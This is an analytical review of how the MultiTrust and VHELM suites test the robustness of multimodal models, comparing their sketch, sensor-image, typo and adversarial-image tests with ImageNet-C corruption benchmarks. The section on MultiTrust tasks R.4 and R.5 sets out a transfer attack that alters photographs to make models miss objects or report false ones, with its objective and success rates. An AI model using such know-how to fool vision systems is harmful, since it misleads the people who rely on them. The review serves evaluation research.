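# Image corruption in holistic trustworthiness evaluations of multimodal models

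## Image corruption, distribution shift and trustworthiness suites

Image corruption degrades a picture, for example through blur, sensor noise, fog or heavy compression, without changing the right answer to a question about it. Computer-vision researchers have measured for years how much it reduces models' accuracy. A trustworthiness suite tests a model more broadly, scoring it on several dimensions, typically robustness, safety, fairness, privacy and truthfulness. Such suites now exist for multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text. *MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) scores these models on five dimensions, and *VHELM* (Stanford University and three partner institutions, 2024) scores them on nine.

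Both suites score robustness using sketches, paintings, infrared pictures, adversarial images and altered text. Neither paper describes testing robustness on ordinary photographs that have been blurred, compressed or made noisy, the kind of test that readers of the older vision literature would expect. A model's results on the two kinds of test can differ.

### From image to answer

In the common open design, a multimodal model has three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns them into vectors, lists of numbers that record what each patch looks like in its surroundings. A connector, often a small neural network, converts those vectors into the format in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the user's question and writes its answer one piece of text at a time. (Makers of proprietary models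 often do not disclose whether theirs follow this plan.)

Blur degrades the output of the image encoder. The language model gets its visual information only from the encoder, and it can fill gaps with whatever usually appears in such a scene. If the letters on a red octagonal sign are unreadable, the model may still answer "stop", because red octagonal signs nearly always carry that word. The guess is right here, but on an unusual sign the same guess would be a hallucination, an answer that states something the image does not show. A typo in the question does not affect the image encoder.

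### Corruption, distribution shift and attack

Take a photograph of a stop sign and the question "Which word is on the sign?"

Suppose a photograph of a sign is blurred because the camera moved. This is a corruption because nobody chose the blur with the model in mind, and a person can still read the sign. But if the blur is so strong that no trace of the letters remains, a model that declines to read the sign has arguably replied better than one that guesses.

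A clean pencil sketch of a sign can be difficult for a model even though every line is sharp, because the model may have seen few sketches in training. If so, the sketch is an out-of-distribution (OOD) image for that model, though it may be familiar to another. This makes OOD tests hard to build without knowing what a model was trained on. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) left distribution shift out of HELM, its suite for language models, partly because measuring it requires information about the training data. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did test it, on OpenAI's GPT models, but lists as a limitation that OpenAI does not publish the training data, so its OOD tests rest on a hypothesis about what the models had not seen.

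Finally, an attacker can compute a faint pattern and add it to the original photograph so that the model answers "yield", even though a person still sees the same sign. A small change calculated to make a model fail is called an adversarial perturbation.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference between the blur and the attack into two formulas. Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an image with the correct label $y$, and $c$ a corruption from a set $C$, weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the world. Corruption robustness is an average:

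$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\,\big]$$

Adversarial robustness, in a common formulation, is a minimum over all changes $\delta$ whose size stays under a small budget $b$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

A model's average accuracy across corrupted images estimates how often drizzle or camera shake will make it misread a sign, while its minimum accuracy shows how badly it performs when someone deliberately alters the image to fool it. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against adversarial images still made classifiers substantially more robust to common, unplanned corruptions, even though attackers had already bypassed it.

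Suites rarely compute the true minimum. Liang and colleagues judged approximating it infeasible at their scale, because it takes many queries to each model, each adapted to the last answer. Suites usually compute the attack on an open model instead and reuse it on others. When Wang and colleagues did this with text, one attack method run on the small open model Alpaca produced sentences that fooled GPT-4 in 89.2% of cases on a task of matching duplicate questions. But when a reused attack fails, that is only weak evidence that the model would resist an attack built for it.

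The categories overlap somewhat, since a heavily fogged photograph is probably also rare in training. But the standard corruption benchmark separated degraded images from unfamiliar styles in its first version, since superseded. In that version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) offered one dataset for corruptions and another, Icons-50, for new styles of known objects, where a sketch of a stop sign would have belonged. They described robustness to such styles as a new kind of robustness.

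### ImageNet-C and the standard list

Hendrycks and Dietterich made the corruption dataset, ImageNet-C, by algorithmically corrupting the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs for object recognition. They chose 15 types of corruption that are common in natural images and applied each at five levels of severity, for 75 corruptions in all.

| Family | Corruptions | How they arise |
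|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light; the discrete nature of light; bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus; a frosted pane; a fast-moving camera; a camera rushing towards the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall; ice crystals on a lens or window; fog; changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting and object colour; stretching of small regions; enlargement of a low-resolution image; lossy compression |

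Where possible, the algorithm varies the corruption from image to image, so that no two photographs have the same fog. Under the protocol, classifiers should not train on these corruptions. Earlier work had found that a network trained on one kind of blur does not generalise to other blurs, so a model trained on the listed corruptions could score well without being robust in general.

In Hendrycks and Dietterich's first results, AlexNet mislabelled 43.5% of clean images and the newer ResNet-50 mislabelled 23.9%, a little over half as many. On corrupted images, ResNet-50 made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet, averaged over the 15 corruption types. Most of the apparent gain in robustness came from better vision in general, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that relative robustness, the ability to maintain clean performance, had hardly changed. It therefore matters a good deal whether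 a suite reports performance on corrupted images or the drop from clean performance.

ImageNet-C needs some adaptation before it can be used to test multimodal models. It was designed for classifiers that choose one of 1,000 labels, so errors are easy to count, whereas a multimodal model may answer with a sentence, a hedge or a refusal. The benchmark's rule against training on its test corruptions is also hard to enforce. Outsiders cannot check whether a proprietary model was trained on blurred and compressed images, and training data from the web very likely includes many images with JPEG artefacts.

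### The parts of a suite

A suite scores models on a set of qualities, called dimensions here and aspects in MultiTrust and VHELM. Each dimension has one or more tests, and each test is a dataset of inputs with reference answers. In the running example, the inputs are a thousand blurred street signs, and the reference answer for each is the word on the sign. A metric turns a model's answers into a number, and a composite score combines the numbers from all dimensions into a single number or a ranking.

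A model's score can depend on how the evaluator prompts it, a step *VHELM* calls adaptation. *VHELM* scores many tests by exact match, so "The sign reads STOP" would be marked wrong if the reference answer were "stop". The researchers therefore turned questions into multiple choice where they could and asked for a single letter. They still suspect that open models trail proprietary ones partly because they fail to follow simple instructions. A low score on blurred images may therefore partly reflect a model's failure to follow the answer format rather than its failure to recognize what the image shows.

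A higher score is better for accuracy but worse for attack success rate, so an evaluator also has to flip one of them before averaging. For the final aggregation, VHELM uses the mean win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons with the other tested models that a model wins. A model's position therefore depends on which other models are tested as well as on its own answers. Wang and colleagues skip this step and report one score for each dimension, with no overall score.

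### How robustness came to stand beside safety and fairness

The multimodal suites took their dimensions from suites for language models, the earliest of which was HELM, released in November 2022. Liang and colleagues started with the qualities that computer-science conferences list as topics and kept only those that an outsider can measure from a model's inputs and outputs. Robustness met this criterion, as did accuracy, calibration, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The paper excluded privacy because assessing it requires knowing how developers made the model, and "trustworthiness" itself because it depends on the wider social context.

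HELM also measures robustness narrowly. It makes mild changes to a text, such as misspellings or altered capitals, and counts the worst result among the altered versions. These changes are the textual counterpart of blur rather than of an attack, although Hendrycks and Dietterich average over corruptions while HELM takes the worst case. Across 30 models, Liang and colleagues found that accuracy, robustness and fairness correlate strongly. Some of this correlation was to be expected, because HELM's robustness score and its main fairness score are both accuracies on altered copies of the same questions, with typos for robustness, for instance, and a change of dialect for fairness. One exception was TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, which was the third most accurate on the reading comprehension test NarrativeQA, with 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% under the robustness changes.

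DecodingTrust followed in June 2023. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of workshops on trustworthy language processing, counts it among the first holistic evaluation protocols for proprietary models. Three of DecodingTrust's eight dimensions cover robustness to adversarial text, out-of-distribution text, and misleading worked examples in the prompt. The other five are toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy, machine ethics and fairness.

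Its scores for eight models, all from 2023 or earlier, do not show the agreement between dimensions that HELM found. GPT-4 came first on adversarial robustness (64.04 out of 100) and OOD robustness (87.55). Wang and colleagues say it also led on misleading examples, but GPT-3.5 scored higher in their table (81.28 to 77.94). On the social dimensions, the small open model Llama 2 7B Chat beat GPT-4 on toxicity (80.00 to 41.00), stereotype bias (97.60 to 77.00), privacy (97.39 to 66.11) and fairness (100.00 to 63.67).

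The apparent trade-off between robustness and decency may partly reflect how the scores are calculated. The fairness score rewards equal rates of positive predictions across groups, so a model that gave everyone the same prediction would earn 100. Wang and colleagues caution that a high score also indicates weaker predictive ability. A quarter of the OOD score comes from questions about events after the training data ends, and a model that refused every such question would get full marks on that part. A high OOD score can therefore partly reflect caution. Llama 2 scored 99.81 on these questions, above GPT-4's 95.63.

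Later work has mostly kept the dimensions tested in TrustLLM, a suite from 2024. *Position: TrustLLM* (2024) sets out principles for eight dimensions and tests six of them: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It has no benchmark for the other two, transparency and accountability. It reports that trustworthiness and capability generally rise together across 16 models, a finding closer to HELM's than to DecodingTrust's. According to *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), a review that summarises TrustLLM's results, models differed widely in robustness, particularly on open-ended tasks and OOD inputs. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same six dimensions for its language-model tests. MultiTrust uses five of them, leaving out machine ethics, and VHELM extends HELM directly.

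Wang and colleagues tie their robustness tests to the 2023 draft of the European Union's AI Act. The draft made "technical robustness" a key requirement for high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement. It required resilience to malicious actions and to the system's own limitations, including "unexpected situations". The version that the European Parliament adopted in 2023 required technical measures against adversarial examples, data poisoning, model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. Fog on a camera lens seems to fall under unexpected situations, and an attacker's pattern on a stop sign under malicious actions, though Wang and colleagues cite no list of corruptions or pass mark from the draft. Article 15 of the Act as adopted in 2024 covers robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk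 Management Framework (2023) also treats robustness as contributing to trustworthiness.

Robustness has ended up in the same score as safety and fairness, but none of this establishes that it belongs there. The language-model suites differ on how the dimensions relate, and their evidence concerns typos and rephrased sentences, not blurred photographs. Two questions therefore remain open for multimodal models. The first is whether robustness, particularly to corrupted images, correlates with the other dimensions, so that a model that copes with a blurred sign also tends to be safer, fairer or less prone to hallucination. The second is how much it counts in the overall ranking.

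## What MultiTrust tests under robustness

Zhang and colleagues split each of MultiTrust's five dimensions into two sub-aspects and tested them with 32 tasks, which together contain about 23,000 image-text pairs. In 2024 they evaluated 21 models, of which four were proprietary (GPT-4V, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Qwen-VL-Plus) and 17 were open. Several of the open models were variants of the popular LLaVA. These variants share most of their parts, which makes it easier to trace a difference in scores to a particular change in training or components.

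A year later, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, extended the suite under the name MultiTrust-X. They kept the 32 tasks, raised the number of models to 30 and added experiments with eight methods meant to make models more trustworthy. Their definition of robustness covers "distribution shifts or input perturbations in both natural and adversarial scenarios". A photograph blurred by a shaky hand would seem to fit that definition. The suite tests robustness with six tasks:

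| Task | What the model gets | Size | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.1 | Drawings, paintings and other stylised images to describe | 600 | Accuracy |
| R.2 | Questions about scans, infrared pictures and other sensor images | 1,041 | Score from GPT-4 |
| R.3 | Unusually worded sentences to label as positive or negative, alone or with a picture | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| R.4 | Photographs altered to make the model miss the main object | 100 | Accuracy, attack success rate |
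| R.5 | Photographs altered to make the model report a chosen false object | 100 | Attack success rate |
| R.6 | Sentences altered to fool language models, alone or with a picture | 4,014 | Accuracy |

Tasks R.1 to R.3 cover the OOD sub-aspect, and R.4 to R.6 cover the adversarial one. Only R.4 and R.5 alter ordinary photographs, and they use computed adversarial attacks rather than blur, fog, compression or random noise.

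### Stylised images and weather

The images for R.1 come from COCO-O, which Mao and colleagues published in 2023 as a test for object detectors. It contains images of everyday objects in six domains: sketch, cartoon, painting, tattoo, handmade object and weather. Zhang and colleagues took 100 images from each domain, labelled the most obvious object in each by hand and asked each model to describe the image in detail. GPT-4 then judged only whether the description mentioned the labelled object, so errors about the rest of the image did not affect the score.

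On this lenient measure the models averaged 88.4%, and 19 of the 21 scored between 84.7% and 94.2%. They scored lowest on handmade objects, averaging 81.8%, and highest on paintings, averaging 92.2%. GPT-4V came first and Claude 3 came second to last, with 81.8%. Claude 3 described a crocheted aeroplane as a goldfish and a cartoon refrigerator as a desktop computer. According to Zhang and colleagues, it tends to describe shapes and colours at length and then misidentify the object. They attribute the generally high scores partly to the leniency of the test and partly to the fact that most of the vision encoders derive from CLIP, an image-and-text model that had already proved robust on some unusual images.

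The weather domain is the closest thing in MultiTrust to image corruption. Zhang and colleagues used the original COCO-O rather than another benchmark's copy, partly because the copy lacked this domain. However, they list weather among the "artistic domains" and do not describe the pictures. A weather image might show a bus half hidden by snowfall or a bus in plain view on a snowy street, and only the first would resemble the snow in ImageNet-C. The title of the COCO-O paper includes the phrase "natural distribution shifts", which suggests that Mao and colleagues collected weather pictures rather than adding the weather by algorithm. If so, the pictures have no clean copies, and the drop in accuracy due to the weather is unknown.

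The models averaged 89.9% on weather images and 90.1% on sketches, but some scored very differently on the two. InstructBLIP, an early open model from Salesforce, ranked second of the 21 models on weather with 96.0% and second to last on sketches with 85.0%. With 100 images per domain, a single score near 90% has a standard error of about three points, so small gaps may be noise, but this 11-point gap is probably real. It is a reason to doubt that a model's accuracy on drawings predicts its accuracy in fog or snow.

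Other researchers had largely decided which kinds of image R.1 and R.2 would contain. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), apparently an earlier version of the MultiTrust paper, marks the data for both tasks as off-the-shelf. It marks only the adversarial photographs of R.4 and R.5 as new.

### Scans, infrared and driving scenes

R.2 draws on BenchLMM, a benchmark that Cai and colleagues built in 2023 to test multimodal models on unusual visual styles. Zhang and colleagues chose seven of its categories: infrared, two sets of X-rays (labelled L-Xray and H-Xray), MRI, CT, remote sensing and autonomous driving. They dropped images without a standard answer, which left 1,041. Each image comes with a question about its main content or what to do in the situation shown.

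Zhang and colleagues also replaced BenchLMM's grading method. The original used GPT-3.5 to rate how similar a model's answer was to the reference answer, and it marked answers down for differences in capitalisation or phrasing. The new prompt gives GPT-4 the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and asks for a score of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. To check the new method, they graded 20 samples per category by hand. Across 13 models, the correlation with the human grades averaged 0.622 for the old method and 0.912 for the new one. Most of the gain required both changes, since the new prompt with GPT-3.5 reached 0.673 and the old prompt with GPT-4 reached 0.752.

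The results were much worse than for stylised images:

| Category | Average score of the models (0–100) |
|---|---|
| H-Xray | 58.1 |
| Remote sensing | 58.0 |
| Infrared | 52.3 |
| CT | 44.9 |
| L-Xray | 40.4 |
| MRI | 39.8 |
| Autonomous driving | 35.9 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores to a lack of sensor images in training. That is plausible for MRI, but scores were lowest on the driving scenes, and pictures taken from a car are presumably more common in training data than brain scans. Perhaps the driving questions are harder. A model can also fail on an MRI scan because it lacks medical knowledge, even if it processes the image well. In both cases the image may be sharp. Zhang and colleagues note that the scores roughly track the models' general abilities, including how well they follow instructions.

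Refusals complicate the ranking too. GPT-4V often refused to answer questions about X-rays, so its average of 57.7, the highest, covers only five of the seven categories. It would still lead if every model were averaged over those five, since the next best, the LLaVA variant ShareGPT4V, averages 53.0 on them. But if the two missing categories had counted as zero, GPT-4V would have scored 41.2, below the average model. Claude 3 refused one category, so its average covers six. LLaVA-NeXT had the highest average among models with results in all seven categories, at 54.5, and MiniGPT-4-13B had the lowest average of any model, at 30.3.

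### Random noise beside a text question

The two text tasks use pictures differently, since the text contains everything the model needs for its answer. In R.3, a model labels sentences from DecodingTrust as positive or negative. DecodingTrust had changed the style of these sentences by substituting words or rewriting whole sentences. In R.6, the models judge sentiment, decide whether two questions mean the same thing, or decide whether one sentence follows from another. Attackers had altered these texts to fool language models.

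Zhang and colleagues ran these tasks with no picture, with a relevant picture and with irrelevant ones. They made the relevant pictures with an image generator and took the irrelevant ones from a pool of 30: ten natural photographs, ten blocks of colour and ten pictures of Gaussian noise.

ImageNet-C also uses Gaussian noise, but adds it to photographs in which the object is still visible. MultiTrust's noise images contain only noise, so they test whether a model can ignore a useless image rather than use a damaged one. A model that ignored every image would do just as well when a noise image accompanied a sentence, but it could not read a blurred street sign.

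In R.3, the models that performed worse did so mainly when shown clean pictures. Natural photographs reduced performance by 27.9% for InternLM-XC, 20.7% for ShareGPT4V and about 17% for the two MiniGPT-4 models. Zhang and colleagues think the photographs distracted these models from the text. InstructBLIP did best, with an average accuracy of 91.7%, which they attribute to its language model, FLAN-T5, rather than to its vision components.

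R.6 was harder, and InstructBLIP led again with only 62.5%. Relevant pictures improved GPT-4V's performance by 9.4% and CogVLM's by 12.1%, while natural but irrelevant ones reduced Qwen-VL-Plus's by 9.8%. CogVLM did better with any picture, even noise. Its design fuses text and image deeply, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may work less well with text alone. A noise picture can therefore raise a MultiTrust score, which would be strange in a test of image corruption.

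### Adversarial photographs

R.4 and R.5 share a set of 100 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. Zhang and colleagues gave them simple labels, such as "dog" for every breed. For R.4 they then looked for an altered image $x^{adv}$ that vision encoders would represent as differently as possible from the original $x$:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\|f_i(x^{adv})-f_i(x)\big\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \frac{16}{255}$$

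Each $f_i$ is one of six openly available vision encoders that stand in for the tested models. The sum measures how far the altered image's vectors are from the original's. The constraint keeps each colour value within 16 of its original value, on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack reaches this limit over 50 small changes.

The models then described the altered photographs, with the same prompt as in R.1, and GPT-4 again judged each answer yes or no. Most models had named the main object in over 90% of the clean photographs. Under attack, most fell below 20%, and the average drop was 78.5%. Because the grading method was the same, stricter grading does not explain the contrast with the 88.4% for stylised images. These models had only minor difficulty with sketches and tattoos, but severe difficulty with computed perturbations.

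The attack in R.5 aims more specifically to make the model's description mention an object that is not in the photograph, such as a parrot in a picture of a butterfly. The attacker does this by moving the image's vector towards the vector for the object's name. The attack succeeded over 50% of the time against more than half of the models, including the commercial Qwen-VL-Plus. It succeeded least often against Claude 3 (26.0%) and GPT-4V (27.0%), followed by CogVLM (28.0%) and InternVL-Chat (34.0%). The test used 100 photographs, so one percentage point is one picture, and the order of the first three models could easily have been different.

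CogVLM and InternVL-Chat also stood out in R.4, where they still named the object in 43.0% and 48.0% of the altered photographs. GPT-4V was next, with 31.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the two models' results to their vision encoders, EVA2-CLIP-E and InternViT-6B, which have more parameters than the usual ones and differ considerably from the six stand-ins. This makes an attack that works on the stand-ins less likely to carry over. By contrast, ten of the 17 open models use CLIP's ViT-L encoder, and one of the stand-ins was an encoder of the same type.

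The explanation is reasonable, though two models are too few to tell whether size or unfamiliarity matters more. Zhang and colleagues warn that the advantage might disappear if an attacker added these encoders to the stand-ins. They tentatively extend the argument to proprietary models, whose encoders are unknown and which may also filter noise from images before processing them.

If this is right, we can infer little about blur or fog from the results of R.4 and R.5. Fog does not depend on an attacker's encoder, so CogVLM and InternVL-Chat would lose this advantage. On COCO-O's weather images, both scored above average, at 97.0% and 94.0%. But mPLUG-Owl2, which did much worse on the adversarial sub-aspect, also reached 94.0%.

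R.4 is still close to a corruption test. It starts from ordinary photographs, limits how much they are changed, and measures accuracy before and after the change. Zhang and colleagues don't report a control that replaces the computed pattern with random noise of the same strength on the same hundred photographs. Without one, we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy came from the attack's design and how much any noise of that size would have caused.

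Zhang and colleagues also recorded whether models noticed that something was wrong with the image. GPT-4V mentioned noise, low quality or a similar problem in 29.0% of its descriptions in R.4 and 64.0% in R.5, where the alterations are more visible. The figures for LLaVA-NeXT were 15.0% and 27.0%, and the averages across all models were only 3.2% and 9.1%. GPT-4V described an altered image of a panda as an abstract or heavily processed photo of low resolution. They count such remarks as a sign of robustness. This is sensible, and the same information would be just as useful for a badly blurred photograph, but their formula for the adversarial score has no separate term for these remarks.

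### How far the models spread

Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the differences between models on OOD inputs as "non-drastic". That is fair for the image descriptions in R.1 but less so for R.2, where the averages range from 30.3 to 57.7. Scores in remote sensing differ even more, with MiniGPT-4-L2 at 12.8 and LLaVA-NeXT at 76.5.

The MultiTrust-X leaderboard gives each model a score out of 100 for each sub-aspect. For the OOD sub-aspect, Zhang and colleagues list scores from 57.82 for Otter, an early open model, to 81.99 for GPT-4o. The table below shows some of these scores beside the adversarial scores and the 2024 results for R.1 and R.2, where these exist. The newest of these models date from 2024, and developers have since replaced most of them, so the scores are a historical record.

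| Model | R.1: stylised images | R.2: sensor images | OOD score | Adversarial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | – | 81.99 | 56.06 |
| GPT-4V | 94.2 | 57.7 | 80.93 | 55.89 |
| Qwen2-VL-Chat | – | – | 78.97 | 38.97 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 92.0 | 54.0 | 78.38 | 50.39 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 88.2 | 54.5 | 76.49 | 39.38 |
| InternVL2-8B | – | – | 75.39 | 38.90 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 92.8 | 53.2 | 75.18 | 36.64 |
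| mPLUG-Owl2 | 90.0 | 47.5 | 74.86 | 36.31 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 89.8 | 53.2 | 74.13 | 30.75 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89.7 | 50.0 | 74.12 | 28.45 |
| InstructBLIP | 88.7 | 41.8 | 74.08 | 33.22 |
| CogVLM | 92.0 | 49.8 | 74.07 | 53.12 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 84.7 | 45.9 | 73.13 | 20.31 |
| InternVL-Chat | 91.8 | 47.7 | 71.68 | 55.21 |
| LVIS-Instruct4V | 88.2 | 48.8 | 64.16 | 29.06 |
| MiniGPT-4-L2 | 86.5 | 35.5 | 63.00 | 35.38 |
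| Otter | 79.7 | 40.3 | 57.82 | 24.02 |

In MultiTrust's results, a model's OOD score is a poor guide to how well it handles adversarial attacks. CogVLM and LLaVA-1.5-7B score almost the same on OOD inputs, at 74.07 and 74.12, but differ by almost 25 points on adversarial ones. InternVL-Chat scores lower than most of the models on OOD inputs but is close to the top on adversarial ones.

The OOD score also mixes vision with language, since its average includes the text task R.3. InstructBLIP trails LLaVA-1.5-13B by more than 11 points on sensor images but gets almost the same OOD score because it is so good at labelling sentences. LVIS-Instruct4V uses the same language model and type of vision encoder as LLaVA-1.5-13B and comes within five points of it on both image tasks, but finishes ten points behind on OOD robustness. The published scores imply that its accuracy on R.3 was about 55%, against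 79% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, so most of the gap between the two models' OOD scores comes from the text task.

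## What VHELM tests under robustness

VHELM's nine dimensions are visual perception, knowledge, reasoning, bias, fairness, multilinguality, robustness, toxicity and safety. It has no separate dimension for privacy or hallucination. It uses 21 existing datasets, each assigned to one or more dimensions, and altered copies of a few of them. It tests 22 models (16 proprietary and six open) from six developers. According to the VHELM paper, earlier benchmark papers and the developers' own reports had covered robustness for only four of these models.

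VHELM tested the models zero-shot, with no worked examples in the prompt, because that is how most laypeople use a model. For each scenario (a dataset, or part of one, used for a particular task), it used at most 1,000 randomly chosen items. It did not compute error bars, because repeated runs would have cost too much. A score of 85% on 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so gaps of a point or two between models may be due to chance. The run ended in September 2024, and the scores, like MultiTrust's, are now historical.

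### Misspelt questions and unusual pictures

*VHELM* defines robustness as "producing desired answers under invariant perturbations of the input text", such as typos. Taken literally, this definition excludes blurred photographs. The tests are somewhat broader, since two of the four robustness datasets, Unicorn and Bingo, use unusual images.

The other two are VQAv2, which has simple questions about everyday photographs, and A-OKVQA, whose questions need some outside knowledge. VHELM alters the questions using the text changes from HELM. In its VQAv2 example, "Where is the horse?" becomes "Where is tjhe horse?", and the right answer is still "on sidewalk". In its A-OKVQA example, which asks how to tell that a building is under construction (there is a crane), the only change is that the first letter is now lowercase. Both tests leave the photographs unchanged, so the vision encoder gets the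 same input as before.

Unicorn, published by Tu and colleagues in 2023, has two main sets of questions. Sketchy-VQA uses drawings of objects, and a typical question is "Is this a sketch ship in the image?" OODCV-VQA uses photographs from OOD-CV, a 2022 benchmark with the phrase "individual nuisances in natural images" in its title. If those nuisances include bad weather, Unicorn contains some naturally degraded photographs, as MultiTrust's R.1 may. VHELM gives no separate score for them.

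Bingo, which Cui and colleagues built in 2023, has 308 images and 370 questions meant to provoke hallucinations. VHELM divides it between three dimensions. Pictures from different parts of the world count towards fairness, pictures containing text in different languages count towards multilinguality, and the rest count towards robustness. That remainder includes:

- Counterfactual images, which contradict what a model has probably learnt. A red octagonal sign with the word "go" on it would be one.
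- Composites of several similar pictures, which a model may mix up.
- Misleading questions. One item asks the model to confirm that two squares in a picture are the same colour, and its twin asks it to confirm that they are not. A model that agrees both times has followed the question rather than the image.

Most VHELM tests score answers by exact match, but Bingo's answers are too varied for that, so a second model, Prometheus-Vision, compares each answer with a reference answer and rates it from 1 to 5. A rating of 2 means the answer follows the instructions but is completely wrong, 3 means partly wrong, and 4 means nearly right. The VHELM paper shows that these ratings can be badly wrong. In one example from another dataset, Prometheus-Vision gave a 4 to an answer that recommended the wrong chess move.

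None of these tests blurs a photograph, adds noise to it or compresses it. VHELM describes sketches and uncommon images as "visual perturbations", but a sketch of a ship is a different picture, with no unperturbed original to compare it with. The benchmark can therefore measure how much accuracy a model loses to typos, but not how much it loses to an unusual image.

The team may have chosen its image tests partly because they were readily available. Haoqin Tu, the lead author of Unicorn, also co-authored *VHELM*, and Yiyang Zhou and Huaxiu Yao worked on all three projects.

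### What typos cost

Three of the open models scored 3.1% or less on VQAv2 even without typos, probably because they ignored the required answer format. The other 19 averaged 78.1% on the original questions and 72.7% on the misspelt ones, a loss of 5.4 points. On A-OKVQA the same 19 lost only 1.7 points. Unlike VQAv2, A-OKVQA offers answer options, which may help a model work out what a misspelt question means.

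The researchers call the loss slight and conclude that models are generally robust to minor typos. That is fair for GPT-4o, but Palmyra Vision, from the company Writer, lost 11.1 points on VQAv2. The researchers also appear to have swapped two models' typo scores on VQAv2. The printed figures show Gemini 1.5 Flash (001) losing 18.3 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro (001) gaining 3.1. Swapping the scores back gives losses of 4.5 and 10.7 points, close to the 4.5 and 9.4 points that the models' May preview versions lost.

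VHELM also rewrites VQAv2 and A-OKVQA questions in African-American English and counts the results towards fairness. Its example is "Where is da horse?" The change is about as small as the typo in "Where is tjhe horse?" and has a similar effect. The printed figures show the 19 models losing about 4.5 points on VQAv2, though one column seems to repeat another model's scores. The researchers write that fairness and robustness are interchangeable when the wording of a question changes, and that a change of dialect counts as both. Some correlation between the two dimensions is therefore to be expected, as in HELM.

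### Results on unusual images

On Unicorn, two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash tied for first at 88.6%, ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 82.9%. If the test used close to 1,000 items, this gap is probably too large to be chance. Near the bottom, the two PaliGemma models, small open models from Google, scored 20.8% and 23.0%, and Qwen-VL Chat scored 0.6%. If most of the items are yes-or-no questions like the example, guessing would score about 50%, so these low scores probably reflect answers in the wrong format more than poor vision.

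VHELM presents these results as showing that multimodal models "are not robust to distribution shifts". The evidence for this is weak. Typos lowered the models' scores only slightly, and without a matching set of ordinary pictures, nobody can tell whether 88.6% is a drop from 90% or from 99%.

The table shows selected results, with losses from typos in brackets, in percentage points. The last column covers VizWiz, which VHELM counts under visual perception.

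| Model | Unicorn (%) | Bingo (1–5) | VQAv2 with typos (%) | A-OKVQA with typos (%) | VizWiz (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 81.5 | 3.54 | 81.8 (2.6) | 89.1 (1.4) | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 82.9 | 3.60 | 78.7 (2.0) | 87.8 (2.0) | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.2 | 3.78 | 72.3 (2.1) | 85.1 (1.0) | 73.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 87.1 | 3.26 | 71.1 (6.5) | 86.6 (1.5) | 65.1 |
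| Gemini 1.5 Flash (May preview) | 88.6 | 3.10 | 77.4 (4.5) | 83.9 (1.1) | 70.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.2 | 3.70 | 75.5 (2.0) | 83.5 (1.4) | 61.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 52.5 | 3.66 | 71.4 (3.6) | 70.8 (2.8) | 45.2 |
| Palmyra Vision | 84.0 | 3.21 | 70.5 (11.1) | 84.1 (2.5) | 72.3 |
| IDEFICS 2 | 62.9 | 1.69 | 81.5 (4.6) | 77.5 (2.0) | 64.3 |
| PaliGemma 448 | 20.8 | 1.32 | 76.9 (6.6) | 61.6 (2.5) | 82.2 |

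The two image tests rank the models' robustness differently. Claude 3 Opus was the worst proprietary model on Unicorn but the fourth best of all models on Bingo, while Gemini 1.5 Flash led on Unicorn and came in the middle on Bingo. Among the 16 proprietary models, the two rankings are negatively correlated, with a rank correlation of about −0.69. Several of these models are versions of one another, so this is weaker evidence than 16 independent models would give.

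Grading may contribute to the disagreement, since a long answer that fails exact match might still score well with Prometheus-Vision. Claude 3 Opus also beat every Gemini model on Vibe-Eval but trailed some of them on Flickr30k image captions. Prometheus-Vision rates both tests, so grading is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The tests also differ in that a model must recognise a ship in a rough drawing from little visual detail, whereas many Bingo items test whether it can avoid being misled by the question or its own expectations.

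### Conflicting claims about GPT-4o

*VHELM* makes two claims about GPT-4o's robustness that are hard to reconcile. Its introduction lists robustness, along with bias and toxicity, among the areas where GPT-4o does not perform as well as other models. But its findings report a 100% win rate for the May version across all robustness tests, which would mean that it beat every other model on every test.

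The detailed scores don't fully support either claim. The May version came first on both typo tests, but tenth of 22 on Unicorn and sixth on Bingo. On average across the four tests, the May and August versions tied for first, each winning 83% of its comparisons. No other model won more than 75%.

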